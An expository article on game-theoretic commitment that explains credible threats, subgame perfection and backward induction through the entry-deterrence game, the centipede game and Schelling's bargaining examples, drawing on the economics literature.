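# Credible threats, subgame perfection and the strategic value of commitment

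## What it means to commit in a game

In game theory, a commitment is a step that a player takes in advance to remove or penalise some of its own later choices. A shop makes a commitment when it signs a contract obliging it to match any rival's price, as does a government when it writes automatic retaliation against foreign tariffs into law. Restricting its own choices may still benefit the shop or the government, because the commitment changes what rival shops or foreign governments expect, and they act on those expectations. *The Benefits of Coarse Preferences* (2022) defines a strategic commitment as a promise to restrict one's own actions that brings an advantage if the other players believe it.

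The hard part of making a threat or promise is getting other players to believe it. It is credible if its maker would have reason to carry it out when the time comes, or would have no choice. Players are usually free to change their minds. In some games, a re-optimiser, meaning a player who at every point picks whatever is best from there on, does worse than a player who has restricted its own later choices, even though re-optimising sounds like good play. Theorists of commitment have tried to settle when this happens and how large the difference is.

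Turocy and von Stengel (2003), in *Game Theory*, credit Heinrich von Stackelberg with formulating, in 1934, the advantage of a firm that can commit itself before its rival chooses. Thomas Schelling made commitment a subject in its own right in "An Essay on Bargaining" (1956) and then in the book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Reinhard Selten introduced subgame perfection in 1965, which rules out equilibria that rest on threats nobody would carry out. His article was about oligopoly, and Econlib quotes him as later saying he had not suspected people would cite it "almost exclusively for the definition of subgame perfectness".

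### Players, strategies and equilibrium

A game consists of players, the choices open to them, and a payoff for each player at each possible outcome. A payoff is a number that measures how much a player likes an outcome, whether because of money, embarrassment, revenge or anything else. If a firm threatens to ruin a competitor and would enjoy doing so, its payoff from carrying out the threat already includes that enjoyment. When chance affects the outcome, players weight each payoff by its probability.

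A game tree shows who moves when. Each branching point belongs to one player, who picks a branch, and every path through the tree ends in an outcome. A strategy is a plan for what a player will do at every point where they might have to choose, including points that play never reaches. Those unreached points matter because a threat is the part of a strategy that deals with a situation the player hopes to avoid.

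Players do not always know where they are in the game tree. Turocy and von Stengel give the example of a startup that hears a large software company announce a competing product. The startup cannot tell whether the company has the product or is bluffing, so it does not know which of two points in the tree it has reached. Points that a player cannot tell apart form an information set, and the player's strategy must prescribe the same action at all of them. Simultaneous choices can be represented the same way, with one player moving second in the tree but without having seen the first move.

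A player's best reply is a strategy that does best against the other players' given strategies. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best reply to the rest. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, gives the usual reason for taking equilibria seriously. If everyone believed a prediction that was not an equilibrium, at least one player would do better by departing from it, so believing the prediction would make it false. This argument is strong when a game has a single equilibrium, but it does not establish which one to expect when there are several.

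Some games have no equilibrium in which every player picks an action with certainty. Turocy and von Stengel describe a software vendor who can inspect customers for breaches of their licence. A customer who cheats gains 10 if not inspected and loses 90 if inspected. The customer would comply if the vendor always inspected, making the inspections a waste of money, but would cheat if the vendor never did. The equilibrium therefore needs mixed strategies, in which a player chooses among actions with set probabilities. An inspection probability of 0.1 makes the customer indifferent between cheating and complying, since the expected gain from cheating is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0. John Nash proved in 1951 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players can use mixed strategies.

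### The entry game

A small game illustrates most of the argument about commitment. An incumbent firm has a market to itself, and an entrant decides whether to enter or stay out. If the entrant stays out, it gets 0 and the incumbent gets 5. If it enters, the incumbent can yield and share the market, which gives both firms 2, or fight by starting a price war, which gives the entrant −1 and the incumbent 0.

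The incumbent can move at only one point, so its strategies are "yield if entry occurs" and "fight if entry occurs". Each cell of the table lists the entrant's payoff first.

| | Incumbent: yield if entry occurs | Incumbent: fight if entry occurs |
|---|---|---|
| **Entrant: enter** | 2, 2 | −1, 0 |
| **Entrant: stay out** | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |

Two cells are Nash equilibria in pure strategies, meaning strategies without randomisation. In the first, the entrant enters and the incumbent yields: the entrant prefers 2 to 0, and the incumbent prefers 2 to 0. In the second, the entrant stays out and the incumbent plans to fight. The entrant prefers 0 to −1, and the incumbent cannot gain by changing its plan, because nobody enters and the plan costs nothing. (Certainty of a fight is more than the second equilibrium needs. If the incumbent plans to fight with probability *p*, entry is worth 2 − 3*p* to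 the entrant, so any *p* of two thirds or more keeps it out.)

The second equilibrium depends entirely on a doubtful threat, because once the entrant is in the market, the incumbent gets 0 from fighting and 2 from not fighting. Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, uses more realistic figures. Monopoly profits are 300, a shared market yields 50 to each firm, a price war yields nothing, and entry costs 10. Both versions address the old question of whether a monopolist can protect its position by threatening a price war. Chicago School economists such as McGee argued against the idea in the 1950s because a price war would hurt the incumbent more than sharing the market would. Rasmusen's analysis supports them for a single episode of entry that nobody expects to recur.

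The table hides the problem because it leaves out the order of moves. In the tree, the incumbent decides after the entrant has entered, but in the table the two appear to choose plans at the same time. John von Neumann argued in 1928 that theorists could reduce any game tree to such a table without loss. Myerson recounts that most game theorists of the 1950s simplified further, using models that recorded only what each coalition of players could guarantee itself. Such models do not distinguish threats that players would carry out from threats they would not. Selten remarked in 1964 that Schelling had raised important questions about how people commit themselves, and that the cooperative approach then in favour excluded those questions by assumption. Myerson sees this as the link between Nash's work and the later theory of games played over time.

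### What the incumbent gains by binding itself

If the incumbent re-optimises, the entrant can work out that the incumbent will yield, so it enters, and the incumbent gets 2. Rasmusen points out that the entrant would ignore an advance announcement that the incumbent will fight, since talk does not change what the incumbent will prefer once the entrant has entered.

Now suppose the incumbent can bind itself to fight. There are two ways to model this. One is to keep the original tree and accept the equilibrium with the threat in it. Rasmusen prefers to change the tree, adding an earlier point at which the incumbent chooses whether to commit, because the modeller can then say exactly which actions a player is able to commit to and which it is not. With that extra move the game runs as follows:

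1. The incumbent either binds itself to fight or leaves itself free.
2. The entrant sees which it has done, and enters or stays out.
3. If the entrant comes in, a bound incumbent fights and a free one does what is best for it, which is to yield.

We can solve the game by working backwards from the end. If the incumbent is free to choose its response, the entrant gets 2 by entering and 0 by staying out, so it enters. If the incumbent has bound itself to fight, the entrant would get −1 by entering, so it stays out and the incumbent never has to fight. The incumbent therefore gets 2 if it stays free and 5 if it binds itself, so it binds itself. The value of commitment is the difference between what a player gets by committing first and its equilibrium payoff when it cannot commit, which is 3 in this game.

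Because of that last fact, the commitment has no downside here if the entrant believes it. If the entrant comes in anyway, the bound incumbent gets 0, whereas an incumbent that could re-optimise would get 2. Commitment therefore risks 2 to gain 3, so it is worthwhile only if the probability that the entrant stays out is greater than 2/5.

The incumbent's commitment cuts the entrant's payoff from 2 to 0, but commitment can also benefit both players. Turocy and von Stengel describe an internet provider who can offer high or low quality and a customer who can buy or not. If the customer buys high-quality service, each gets 2. But low quality costs the provider less whether or not she buys, and if she buys it, the provider gets 3 and she gets 0. Foreseeing this, the customer does not buy, and both get 1. If the provider can commit to high quality and let the customer see that it has, she buys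 and both get 2, because the provider has given up the option that deterred her. Letting the customer commit first would not help, because the provider would still choose low quality, so she would still decline to buy and each would get 1.

### Why fewer options can be better

A person deciding alone, with fixed preferences and information, cannot gain by giving up options, because they can decline to use any option they don't want. If *B* is the set of options left after some are removed from *A*, the best element of *B* is also in *A*, so the best element of *A* is at least as good. The apparent exceptions involve people who expect to change, such as someone who hands over the car keys before a party because they expect to want the wrong thing or judge badly later in the evening.

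The incumbent's preferences do not change in the entry game, and it learns nothing that it did not foresee. The solitary argument still holds if the entrant's move is fixed. Being able to yield is worth 2 to the incumbent if the entrant enters and nothing if it stays out, so losing the option does not help in either case. The whole gain of 3 comes from the entrant's switch from entering to staying out, and the entrant switches because it can see that the incumbent can no longer yield. If the incumbent bound itself in secret, an entrant expecting it to yield would enter, and the incumbent would have to fight.

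Having an opponent also changes the value of information. More information never hurts someone deciding alone, because they can ignore whatever does not help, a point the teaching site Game Theory 101 traces to Blackwell. But it can hurt someone facing a strategic opponent. Wolpert, Olbrich and Jost (2014) note in *Value of information in noncooperative games* that where moving first is an advantage, seeing the first move hurts the player who moves second. The entrant is in this position. If it could show that it had no way of finding out whether the incumbent had bound itself, the incumbent could not influence it by doing so and would gain nothing from trying.

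Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, objects to the usual way of showing that information hurt a player, which is to compare the equilibria of two games that differ in more than what that player knows. Neyman instead embeds both situations in one larger game and refines only that player's information. The player is then never worse off. The objection applies quite well to commitment, because the comparison between 5 and 2 is also between two different games. The incumbent can visibly bind itself in only one of them, and the entrant's knowledge differs between them too.

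An incumbent that can commit has more choices across the whole game tree than one that cannot, because it has an extra move at the start and loses the option to yield only if it uses that move. According to *The (No) Value of Commitment* (2025), economists expect the power to commit to be worth having because a party with that power can still do whatever it would have done without it. This argument implies only that the power is not harmful. It leaves the size of the gain open, and the paper's own result is a condition under which there is no gain.

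The effect of commitment depends on what the player can commit to. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who must announce a definite choice in advance loses every time, while one who can commit to picking each option with probability one third does as well as without commitment. Turocy and von Stengel caution that when more than one player can commit, going first is not necessarily best.

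## Subgame perfection and threats that would not be carried out

The entry game has a Nash equilibrium that depends on an empty threat to fight. As van Damme (2002) explains in *Strategic Equilibrium*, Nash's definition allows this because it requires each player's strategy to be optimal only at points that play reaches with positive probability. The strategy may prescribe a bad choice at points that play does not reach if everyone follows the equilibrium. In 1965, Selten proposed requiring good choices at those points too.

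### Solving the entry game backwards

A subgame is a part of the game tree that players could play as a game of its own. It starts at a single point, known to the player who moves there, and includes everything that can follow. It cannot split an information set, so if a player cannot tell two points apart, the subgame contains both or neither. The whole game also counts as a subgame. The entry game therefore has two subgames, the whole game and the part that begins after the entrant enters, in which only the incumbent has a choice.

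A subgame perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies that forms a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. When players can see all earlier moves, backward induction finds it:

1. Start with the last choice. After entry the incumbent gets 2 from yielding and 0 from fighting, so it yields.
2. Put the result of that choice in its place. Entering now simply leads to 2 for each firm.
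3. Go back to the choice before. The entrant gets 2 from entering and 0 from staying out, so it enters.

The equilibrium in which the entrant enters and the incumbent yields is subgame perfect. The one in which the entrant stays out and the incumbent plans to fight is not, because in the subgame after entry the incumbent would get 0 by fighting and 2 by yielding. The equilibria in which the incumbent plans to fight with a probability of two thirds or more fail for the same reason, since any chance of fighting lowers its payoff once the entrant has entered.

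Selten proved that every finite game tree has at least one subgame perfect equilibrium. If all players see all earlier moves and nobody is ever indifferent between two outcomes, there is exactly one. Ties between outcomes can produce several. In *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information*, Apt and Simon (2022) therefore treat backward induction as a procedure that can break ties in any way. Each way of breaking them leads to a subgame perfect equilibrium, and every subgame perfect equilibrium can be reached like this.

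The payoff table does contain a trace of the same answer, even though it leaves out the order of moves. "Fight if entry occurs" never does better for the incumbent than "yield if entry occurs", and does worse if the entrant enters. Game theorists call such a strategy weakly dominated. Striking it out leaves the entrant facing an incumbent that yields, so it enters. Rasmusen gives a related reason to distrust the plan to fight, which is that it does not survive small mistakes. If the entrant might blunder into the market with probability ε, planning to fight costs the incumbent 2ε and gains it nothing. (Selten built a stricter concept, trembling-hand perfection, on mistakes of this kind in 1975.)

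### Checking one move at a time

The one-shot deviation principle removes most of the work of testing for subgame perfection. In a finite game where players see all earlier moves, a set of strategies is subgame perfect if and only if no player can gain, at any point, by changing its action there once and then going back to its strategy. A player who moves at ten points, with two actions at each, has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 strategies, but testing one of them takes only ten comparisons, one for each point, instead of checking whether any of the other 1,023 would be an improvement somewhere.

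To see why this is enough, suppose that no single change raises the player's payoff but some combination of changes does. From a last point where the new plan differs from the old one, the player has changed only one action. By assumption that change does not raise the payoff, so undoing it does not lower the payoff. The same argument applies to a last remaining change, and so on back through the tree, until the player has undone every change without losing anything, so the combination cannot have been an improvement. Hillas and Kohlberg (1996), in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*, use much the same reasoning to show that solving a game backwards always ends in a subgame perfect equilibrium, and they compare it to dynamic programming, the standard method for planning one person's decisions over time.

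The comparisons have to cover points off the path. In the entry game, checking only the entrant's choice would not rule out the empty threat, since staying out is right for an entrant who expects a fight. The proof also starts from the last change to a player's plan, and an endless game may not have one. Suppose a player can stop or continue in every period, and gets 1 for continuing for ever and 0 for stopping at any time. If the plan is to stop whenever possible, continuing just once gains nothing, yet continuing for ever gains 1. Discounting future payoffs rules out such cases, because changes in the distant future then hardly matter.

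### Commitments as moves in the tree

Under subgame perfection, a player cannot gain by threatening something it would rather not do, unless the game tree gives it a way to bind itself. If the player can bind itself, subgame perfection applies to the longer tree, in which binding itself is the first move.

That tree has four subgames: the whole game, one starting with the entrant's choice against a bound incumbent, one starting with its choice against a free incumbent, and one starting with the free incumbent's response to entry. The threat to fight is part of a subgame perfect equilibrium because nobody has to choose against their own interest to carry it out.

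A penalty for yielding works as well as removing the option to yield. Suppose the incumbent signs a contract under which it pays a fine *F* to an outsider if it yields. Yielding is then worth 2 − *F* and fighting is still worth 0, so the incumbent fights if *F* is greater than 2. The entrant then stays out, so the incumbent never pays the fine and keeps the full 5.

### Spending money to make a threat credible

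A firm without access to a contract of this kind may have to spend money instead. *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (Dixit, 1979; published as a journal article in 1980) analysed how an established firm's decisions before entry can change what a potential entrant expects to happen afterwards. To see the central argument in the entry game, suppose that a price war requires equipment costing *C*, that the equipment has no other use, and that the incumbent's payoff of 0 from fighting already allows for this cost. If the incumbent buys the equipment in advance, fighting still gives it 0, because it has only paid earlier. But it has now also paid *C* if no fight takes place, so it gets 2 − *C* if it yields and 5 − *C* if the entrant stays out.

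Working backwards, the incumbent fights after entry if 0 is greater than 2 − *C*, so *C* must exceed 2. The entrant then stays out and the incumbent gets 5 − *C*. If *C* is below 3, this is more than the 2 it would get without spending anything.

| Spent in advance | Incumbent's payoff after entry if it yields | If it fights | Entrant's choice | Incumbent's final payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | enters | 2 |
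| 1 | 1 | 0 | enters | 1 |
| 2.5 | −0.5 | 0 | stays out | 2.5 |
| 3.5 | −1.5 | 0 | stays out | 1.5 |

Spending 1 leaves the incumbent worse off than spending nothing, because the entrant comes in anyway. Spending 3.5 keeps the entrant out but costs more than the incumbent gains by doing so. Even when the spending is worthwhile, the incumbent's net gain is less than 1, compared with 3 if it could commit for free, so making the threat credible uses up at least two thirds of the value of commitment.

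If the incumbent can choose *C* freely, it wants to spend the smallest amount above 2, but no smallest amount exists. At exactly 2 it is indifferent between fighting and yielding. The usual solution is an equilibrium in which it spends exactly 2 and would break the tie by fighting. Rasmusen discusses this as the open-set problem.

A lecture published by MIT OpenCourseWare sets out the standard three-stage form of such models, in which a firm invests before the stages of entry and competition. It stresses that other firms must believe the investment cannot be undone, because the option to resell weakens the commitment. If the incumbent could sell unused equipment for *R*, yielding would be worth 2 − *C* + *R*, and fighting would be credible only if *C* − *R* exceeded 2. Equipment that costs 10 and resells for 9 therefore commits the incumbent no more than equipment that costs 1 and has no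 resale value.

Michael Spence had already argued, in *Entry, Capacity, Investment and Oligopolistic Pricing* (1977), that existing firms keep others out by holding enough capacity to make entry unprofitable, and that they may leave some of it idle as long as nobody enters. The idle capacity deters an entrant only if the entrant believes that the firms would use it. *Entry Deterrence and Predation*, a set of lecture notes from the Athens University of Economics and Business, traces Spence's result to an equilibrium that is not subgame perfect. Dixit allowed the incumbent only threats that it would rationally carry out after entry, so capacity that it would leave idle even then cannot deter entry.

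Idle capacity can still be a credible deterrent. The equipment in the table stands idle when the entrant stays out, but it deters entry because the incumbent would use it if the entrant came in. Allen, Deneckere and colleagues (2000), in *Capacity Precommitment as a Barrier to Entry*, found that an incumbent may hold idle capacity in a model where firms choose capacity in turn, need time to build more, and then compete on price. So whether credible deterrence leaves capacity idle depends on how the firms would compete after entry.

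Schmalensee (1981) used a slightly modified version of Dixit's model to derive a limit on the profit a firm can protect in this way. If demand is linear or concave, the present value of the monopoly profits that the incumbent can protect from entry is at most the capital cost of one firm of minimum efficient scale, the smallest size at which unit cost is lowest. He took this to suggest that entry barriers based on economies of scale are generally unimportant.

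Sunk costs can also help someone with a weak lawsuit. Rasmusen, following Rosenberg and Shavell, considers a plaintiff who sues only to get a settlement. Suppose filing costs 5, going to trial costs the plaintiff another 20 and the defendant 40, and the expected award is 10. The plaintiff would drop the case rather than pay 20 to win 10, so the defendant refuses to settle, and the plaintiff does not sue. But if the plaintiff pays the lawyer's 20 in advance with no refund, going to trial costs nothing more and brings in 10. The defendant now expects to lose 50 at trial and will pay up to 50 to avoid it. A plaintiff who can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer ends up with 25 after costs. The defendant could deter the suit by paying its own lawyers in advance, since the plaintiff could then extract too little to justify suing. Spending 40 this way is worthwhile if the defendant would otherwise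 pay 50, but not if bargaining would have settled the case at 30.

### Rationality at points that rational players never reach

Backward induction needs very little in the original entry game. The incumbent moves once, at the end, and the entrant only has to know that it prefers 2 to 0. Longer games in which the same people move repeatedly are harder to defend. The standard example is the centipede game, which Robert Rosenthal introduced in a 1981 article on predatory pricing. Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, gives payoffs that produce the following three-move version:

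1. Ann stops, and gets 2 while Bob gets 1, or she passes.
2. Bob stops, and gets 4 while Ann gets 1, or he passes.
3. Ann stops, and gets 4 while Bob gets 3, or she passes, and gets 3 while Bob gets 6.

At her last move, Ann would stop, because stopping gets her 4 and passing gets her 3. Bob foresees this and would stop at his move, because stopping gets him 4 and passing would get him 3. Ann therefore stops at once, which gets her 2 instead of 1. Both would do better if play went to the end, and either could make both better off by committing to pass. If Ann could bind herself to pass at her last move, Bob would pass too, and she would get 3 instead of 2. If Bob could bind himself to pass, Ann would pass first and stop at her last move, and he would get 3 instead of 1.

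The problem is that Bob moves only if Ann has passed, which backward induction implies a rational Ann would not do. Yet backward induction also has him predict her last move by assuming that she is rational. Suppose he instead gives her a probability *r* of passing again. Passing is then worth 3 + 3*r* to him and stopping is worth 4, so he passes if *r* is above one third. If Ann expects him to pass with a probability above one third, passing is also the better first move for her, so her first pass may have been rational.

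van Damme calls the disputed assumption "persistent" rationality and notes that von Neumann and Morgenstern had doubts about it in 1944. He lists Rosenthal among its critics. Reny (1995), in *Rational Behaviour in Extensive-Form Games*, argues that players may all believe in one another's rationality at the start, with all of them knowing that they do, and still rationally depart from subgame perfection if that shared belief can break down during play. He also shows, for a particular game, that the belief cannot survive every possible course of play.

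Binmore argues in *Backward Induction and Common Knowledge* that a rational player stays on the equilibrium path because of what they estimate would happen if they left it. Leaving would be irrational, so the other players would be foolish to ignore that evidence of irrationality when they respond. He concludes that any adequate model of a player must allow for irrational behaviour. He also defends another equilibrium of the three-move game, in which Ann stops at once but Bob would pass with probability one third if she passed. With the payoffs above, Ann then gets 2 on average from either first move, so both are rational for her.

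Robert Aumann took the opposite side in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995), which proved that if the players' rationality is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on, then play follows the backward induction path in any game where players see all earlier moves. "Rational" here covers what a player would do at every point in the game, including points the player knows play will not reach. Binmore accepts that such conclusions follow from their premises but thinks the premises describe the wrong model. Capretta, in *Common Knowledge as a Coinductive Modality*, has since verified Aumann's theorem in Coq, a computer system for checking proofs, so the dispute is about the assumptions.

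Aumann's 1998 article avoids the contested assumption for the centipede game by assuming only that, at the start, it is common knowledge that each player will choose rationally at the points play actually reaches. If play reached Ann's last move, she would stop there, and Bob, knowing this, would already have stopped to get 4 instead of 3. Play therefore never gets that far. If it reached Bob, he would stop and leave Ann with 1, so she stops at the beginning and takes 2. Aumann acknowledges that this weaker assumption is not enough in every game. It also does not resolve Binmore's complaint that stopping is right only if passing would have turned out worse, which depends on what Bob would do after a pass.

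Halpern, in *Substantive rationality and backward induction*, traces much of the disagreement to the phrase "if play were to reach this point". Robert Stalnaker had proved that common knowledge of rationality does not imply backward induction, apparently contradicting Aumann. Halpern shows that both results hold, under different readings of the phrase. The result depends on whether reaching an unexpected point may change a player's beliefs about what the others will do next. Binmore himself later argued, in *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem* (2012), that Aumann's claim is justifiable if one reinterprets "knowledge" suitably.

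Hillas and Kohlberg offer a more practical defence. They treat backward induction as a series of tests. In each test, one supposes that a rational player made the unexpected move and checks whether it could have benefited that player. If it could not, the player has no reason to make it, and what would follow hardly matters. This works well when a move is bad whatever happens next. They admit that it is less convincing when, as with Ann's first pass, a move looks irrational only after one has worked out the replies to it. But if one drops the assumption of rationality after every deviation, few restrictions remain beyond those of Nash equilibrium.

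For threats, the objection is weakest when the threatener has one decision left and has done nothing surprising. In the entry game, the entrant has no reason to doubt that the incumbent will yield. That prediction is much less secure if the incumbent will face more entrants, who may learn something from an early fight. The best-known case is Selten's own chain-store game, in which one firm faces possible entry in a series of towns. Backward induction implies that the firm will yield in every town, but van Damme reports that even people who accept the logic expect the firm to fight at first.

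## Schelling on how to bind oneself

Selten's test takes the game tree as given, including any move that lets the incumbent bind itself to fight. Whether a real firm has such a move depends on who would sign the contract, whether a court would enforce it and whether the entrant would hear of it. Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) examined this practical side of the problem nine years before Selten's article, including what an opponent can do in response.

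In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, a short recollection from 1993, Schelling dates the idea to graduate school, when he was reading reviews of von Neumann and Morgenstern's book on game theory but had not read the book itself. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, beginning with the Marshall Plan. In *Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self*, Fontaine (2024) traces the essay to the aid negotiations and considers it anachronistic to read military concerns into it. The essay does mention massive retaliation, but most of its cases are about matters such as wages, tariffs and the price of a house.

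"An Essay on Bargaining" examines bargaining in which more for one side means less for the other. A buyer and a seller usually have a range of prices that both prefer to no sale. Wherever they settle in that range, at least one of them would have given way further to save the deal, and the other knows it, so the range alone does not determine a price. Each side concedes only when it concludes that the other will not. Being unable to concede is therefore an advantage, while wealth, intelligence and skill in debate may not be. Schelling notes that a government too weak to collect taxes may receive aid that donors would refuse if it could manage its own finances.

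### The house and the bet

A buyer values a house at $20,000 and wants to buy it for $16,000. Telling the seller that $16,000 is his limit achieves little if the seller knows what the house is worth to him. Schelling's solution is to make the statement true. If the buyer likes the house because it is near his business, he could move the business far enough away that the house was worth only $16,000 to him, but then he would gain nothing by buying it at that price.

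Suppose instead that he makes an irrevocable, enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000 for the house, or forfeit $5,000. Buying at $18,000 would have gained him $2,000 without the bet, but now he would lose $3,000. He would lose at least $1,000 at any price above $16,000, so he would rather walk away. At $16,000 he still gains $4,000. A seller who sees the bet and prefers $16,000 to no sale has no reason to hold out, except spite.

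Like the incumbent's fine for yielding in the entry game, the bet costs nothing if it works. But the forfeit must be large enough. If it were only $3,000, the buyer would still be willing to pay almost $17,000. The seller could then hold out for that price, and the buyer would have to pay the forfeit as well.

The seller can get around the bet by offering the third party a modest sum to release the buyer. The third party collects nothing if the house sells for $16,000, so they would be better off with even $100. The seller can also credibly threaten to sell at $16,000 if the third party refuses, since the seller would do that anyway. Once released, the buyer would again pay up to $20,000. Schelling argues that the forfeit only transfers money from one person to another, so if everyone concerned can bargain together, the range of possible prices does not change.

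The bet therefore works only if the third party is harder to deal with than the buyer. The seller can gain at most $4,000 by breaking the bet, so it holds if finding and paying off the third party would cost more than that. Schelling suggests betting with many people, which would make it expensive to bring them all into the negotiation. He also imagines firms that specialise in holding such contracts and depend on a reputation for never renegotiating them.

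Later theorists showed that the weakness is general. Gerratana and Koçkesen (2009) explain in *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts* that a contract with a third party changes the outcome of a game by committing a player to act against its own interest at some point off the equilibrium path. If play reached that point, the player and the third party could both gain by rewriting the contract. When they can do so without friction, only the subgame perfect outcomes of the original game survive. In the entry game, an incumbent facing entry could offer the outsider a small part of its payoff of 2 to cancel the fine, and an entrant who foresaw this would enter.

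Frictions can restore the commitment. Gerratana and Koçkesen study a third party who cannot see what the other side has done, so cannot tell whether a request for new terms is justified. In one of their examples, the third party refuses the request and the commitment holds, but in another it fails despite the same friction. They also cite a 1988 model by Dewatripont in which an incumbent signs a contract with a labour union. By the time the union can propose new terms, the incumbent has private information about its payoffs, and the original contract may deter entry.

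### When both sides can commit

Schelling sets the practical difficulties aside by imagining a society in which everyone accepts the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. If the buyer is first to say "$16,000, cross my heart", the seller can only accept or refuse, and accepts. If the seller first says $19,000 in the same way, the buyer pays that. Bargaining becomes a race to make the first firm offer. If only some people accept the words as binding, and everyone knows who they are, only they can commit to a price.

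Now suppose that the buyer and seller must bargain by letter, and that a commitment binds its writer once signed, but the other side learns of it only when the letter arrives. Both may sign before either letter is delivered. The buyer then cannot pay more than $16,000 and the seller cannot accept less than $19,000, so there is no sale.

We can see how much damage this can do by adding some numbers. Suppose the seller would accept anything above $15,000, each side can send one letter, and they settle at $17,500 if neither signs a commitment. Each cell lists the buyer's gain first.

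| | Seller signs for $19,000 | Seller does not sign |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer signs for $16,000** | 0, 0 | 4,000, 1,000 |
| **Buyer does not sign** | 1,000, 4,000 | 2,500, 2,500 |

Each does better by signing if the other signs with probability below 0.6. In two equilibria exactly one of them signs, but nothing in the situation determines who. In the remaining equilibrium each signs with probability 0.6. They then lose the sale 36% of the time, and each gains $1,600 on average, compared with $2,500 if neither had been able to commit.

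More moderate commitments do less harm. If the letters bound the buyer to $17,000 and the seller to $18,000, each would sign with probability 0.2 in the corresponding equilibrium. They would lose the sale only 4% of the time and gain $2,400 each on average. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences draws a similar lesson in *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), using a game in which two countries decide whether to mobilise over a disputed territory. For plausible payoffs, improving the position of the country that backs down makes war less likely.

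Poor communication can also favour one side. If everyone knows that the buyer cannot receive letters, the seller's commitment cannot stop the buyer from signing one of his own, so they can avoid a stalemate only if the seller does not commit himself.

### What the devices change

Real negotiators have no such formula and must use whatever their circumstances offer. They can, for example, change who has the authority to concede. If a board of directors authorises its agent to pay $16,000 and cannot meet again for months, the agent has no power to offer more. American officials gain a similar advantage when Congress has written their position into law and will not reconvene in time to change it. Union leaders can bind themselves less formally. If they expect management to offer $1.60 an hour, they may persuade their members that only incompetent negotiators would settle for much less than $2.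 Conceding would then put the leaders' own jobs at risk.

An agent may also have different incentives from the person it represents. An insurance company can threaten to sue over a road accident more convincingly than a motorist can, because it has a reputation to protect in later accidents. But the other side has to know the agent's instructions or incentives. Fershtman and Gneezy report the criticism that an agent's pay scheme cannot serve as a commitment if the other side does not see it. However, Fershtman and Kalai found conditions under which even hidden delegation affects a simple bargaining game.

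A public pledge leaves negotiators free to concede but penalizes them for doing so. National representatives can arrange matters so that their own public will accuse them of appeasement for every small concession. (*Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, a recent paper by Dutta, presents a model in which the power to commit comes entirely from such penalties, which depend on what each side has demanded.) The public must be able to see both the opening demand and the final settlement, so an opponent with no public of its own may insist on secret talks. Both sides may prefer secrecy if they fear making incompatible pledges.

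Linked negotiations also make conceding more damaging. A union that deals with many plants can point out that conceding at one would weaken its position at all the others, while a company with one plant and one union has no comparable argument. If the same two parties will meet again, each can stake its reputation with the other on standing firm.

Linking can also change what there is to bargain over. Schelling considers two projects, each costing 3 and worth 2 to A and 4 to B, where one party must carry out each project alone and cannot receive compensation. If they discuss the projects separately, A won't spend 3 to gain 2, so B carries out both for a net gain of 2, and A gains 4 at no cost. B can instead offer to carry out one project if A carries out the other, and threaten to abandon both if A refuses. A then accepts, because it can spend 3 to gain 4. B's net gain rises to 5 and A's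 falls to 1. But B must make the threat believable, because if A refused, B would do better to carry out both projects than to abandon them. A's best protection is to keep the second project off the agenda.

Tying a demand to a principle gives a negotiator a natural place to stop conceding. A union would struggle to convince anyone that it could never accept less than $2.07½ an hour, because $2.02¼ looks much the same. If the figure follows from a rule about profit sharing or the cost of living, accepting less means giving up the rule. Likewise, a government that has always refused to recognise regimes imposed by force can make a concession harder for itself by presenting it as a breach of that policy.

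A player can sometimes arrange things so that only the other side can still prevent a disaster. Schelling borrows a legal term for this, the "last clear chance", which refers to the period before an accident when only one party can still prevent it. A driver who speeds up until he cannot stop leaves the other driver to avoid the collision, provided the other driver knows this. Government departments do something similar when they spend their annual budget early and then present an urgent need for more.

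In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling gives the example of the ancient Greek commander Xenophon. Threatened by an attack, Xenophon placed his troops with their backs to an impassable ravine so that they would have to fight. When he had to attack a hill himself, he left the defenders a way out. Fileva (2012), reviewing a later collection of Schelling's essays, notes that Schelling credited Xenophon rather than himself with inventing the concept of commitment.

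A threat too large to be believed may become credible if it is divided into small steps. A recipient may doubt a donor's threat to end all aid, because carrying it out would hurt the donor too. A threat to cut aid slightly for each small misuse of funds is easier to believe, and the first few cuts show that more will follow. The steps have to be visible, however. In 1950 the American agency running the Marshall Plan said it would vary each country's aid according to the soundness of its policies. It had not fixed the base figures, so nobody could have checked whether it had raised or lowered a country's aid, and Schelling reports that the scheme "suffered from implausibility".

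Promises can also be divided into smaller parts. Suppose two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. If they alternate payments, with a hundred instalments each, neither risks more than $10,000 at a time. But whoever owes a known last instalment loses nothing by keeping the money, and by backward induction this can put every earlier payment in doubt, including the first. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences says that economists needed more than forty years to work out the argument fully. It credits Lockwood and Thomas (2002) with showing that two players who take turns contributing to a public good can often achieve much more than in a single round, because each implicitly threatens to stop raising its contributions if the other does. Full efficiency requires strong further assumptions, such as no discounting of the future.

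### Defences

The best defence against a threat is to act before anyone makes it. For example, a police officer can write a car's licence number on a numbered, unerasable ticket before speaking to the driver, so that the driver cannot prevent the ticket with a threat. Someone who cannot act at once may be able to commit to acting. A threat can then no longer deter them and would only make the mutual damage certain. Being visibly unable to comply can also help. Schelling mentions trucks with signs saying that the driver does not control the alarm and lock system.

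Another defence is to be unreachable, since a kidnapper who cannot contact the victim's family cannot demand a ransom. Being out of town may discourage someone from making a threat, but it is useless once that person has committed to carrying out the threat.

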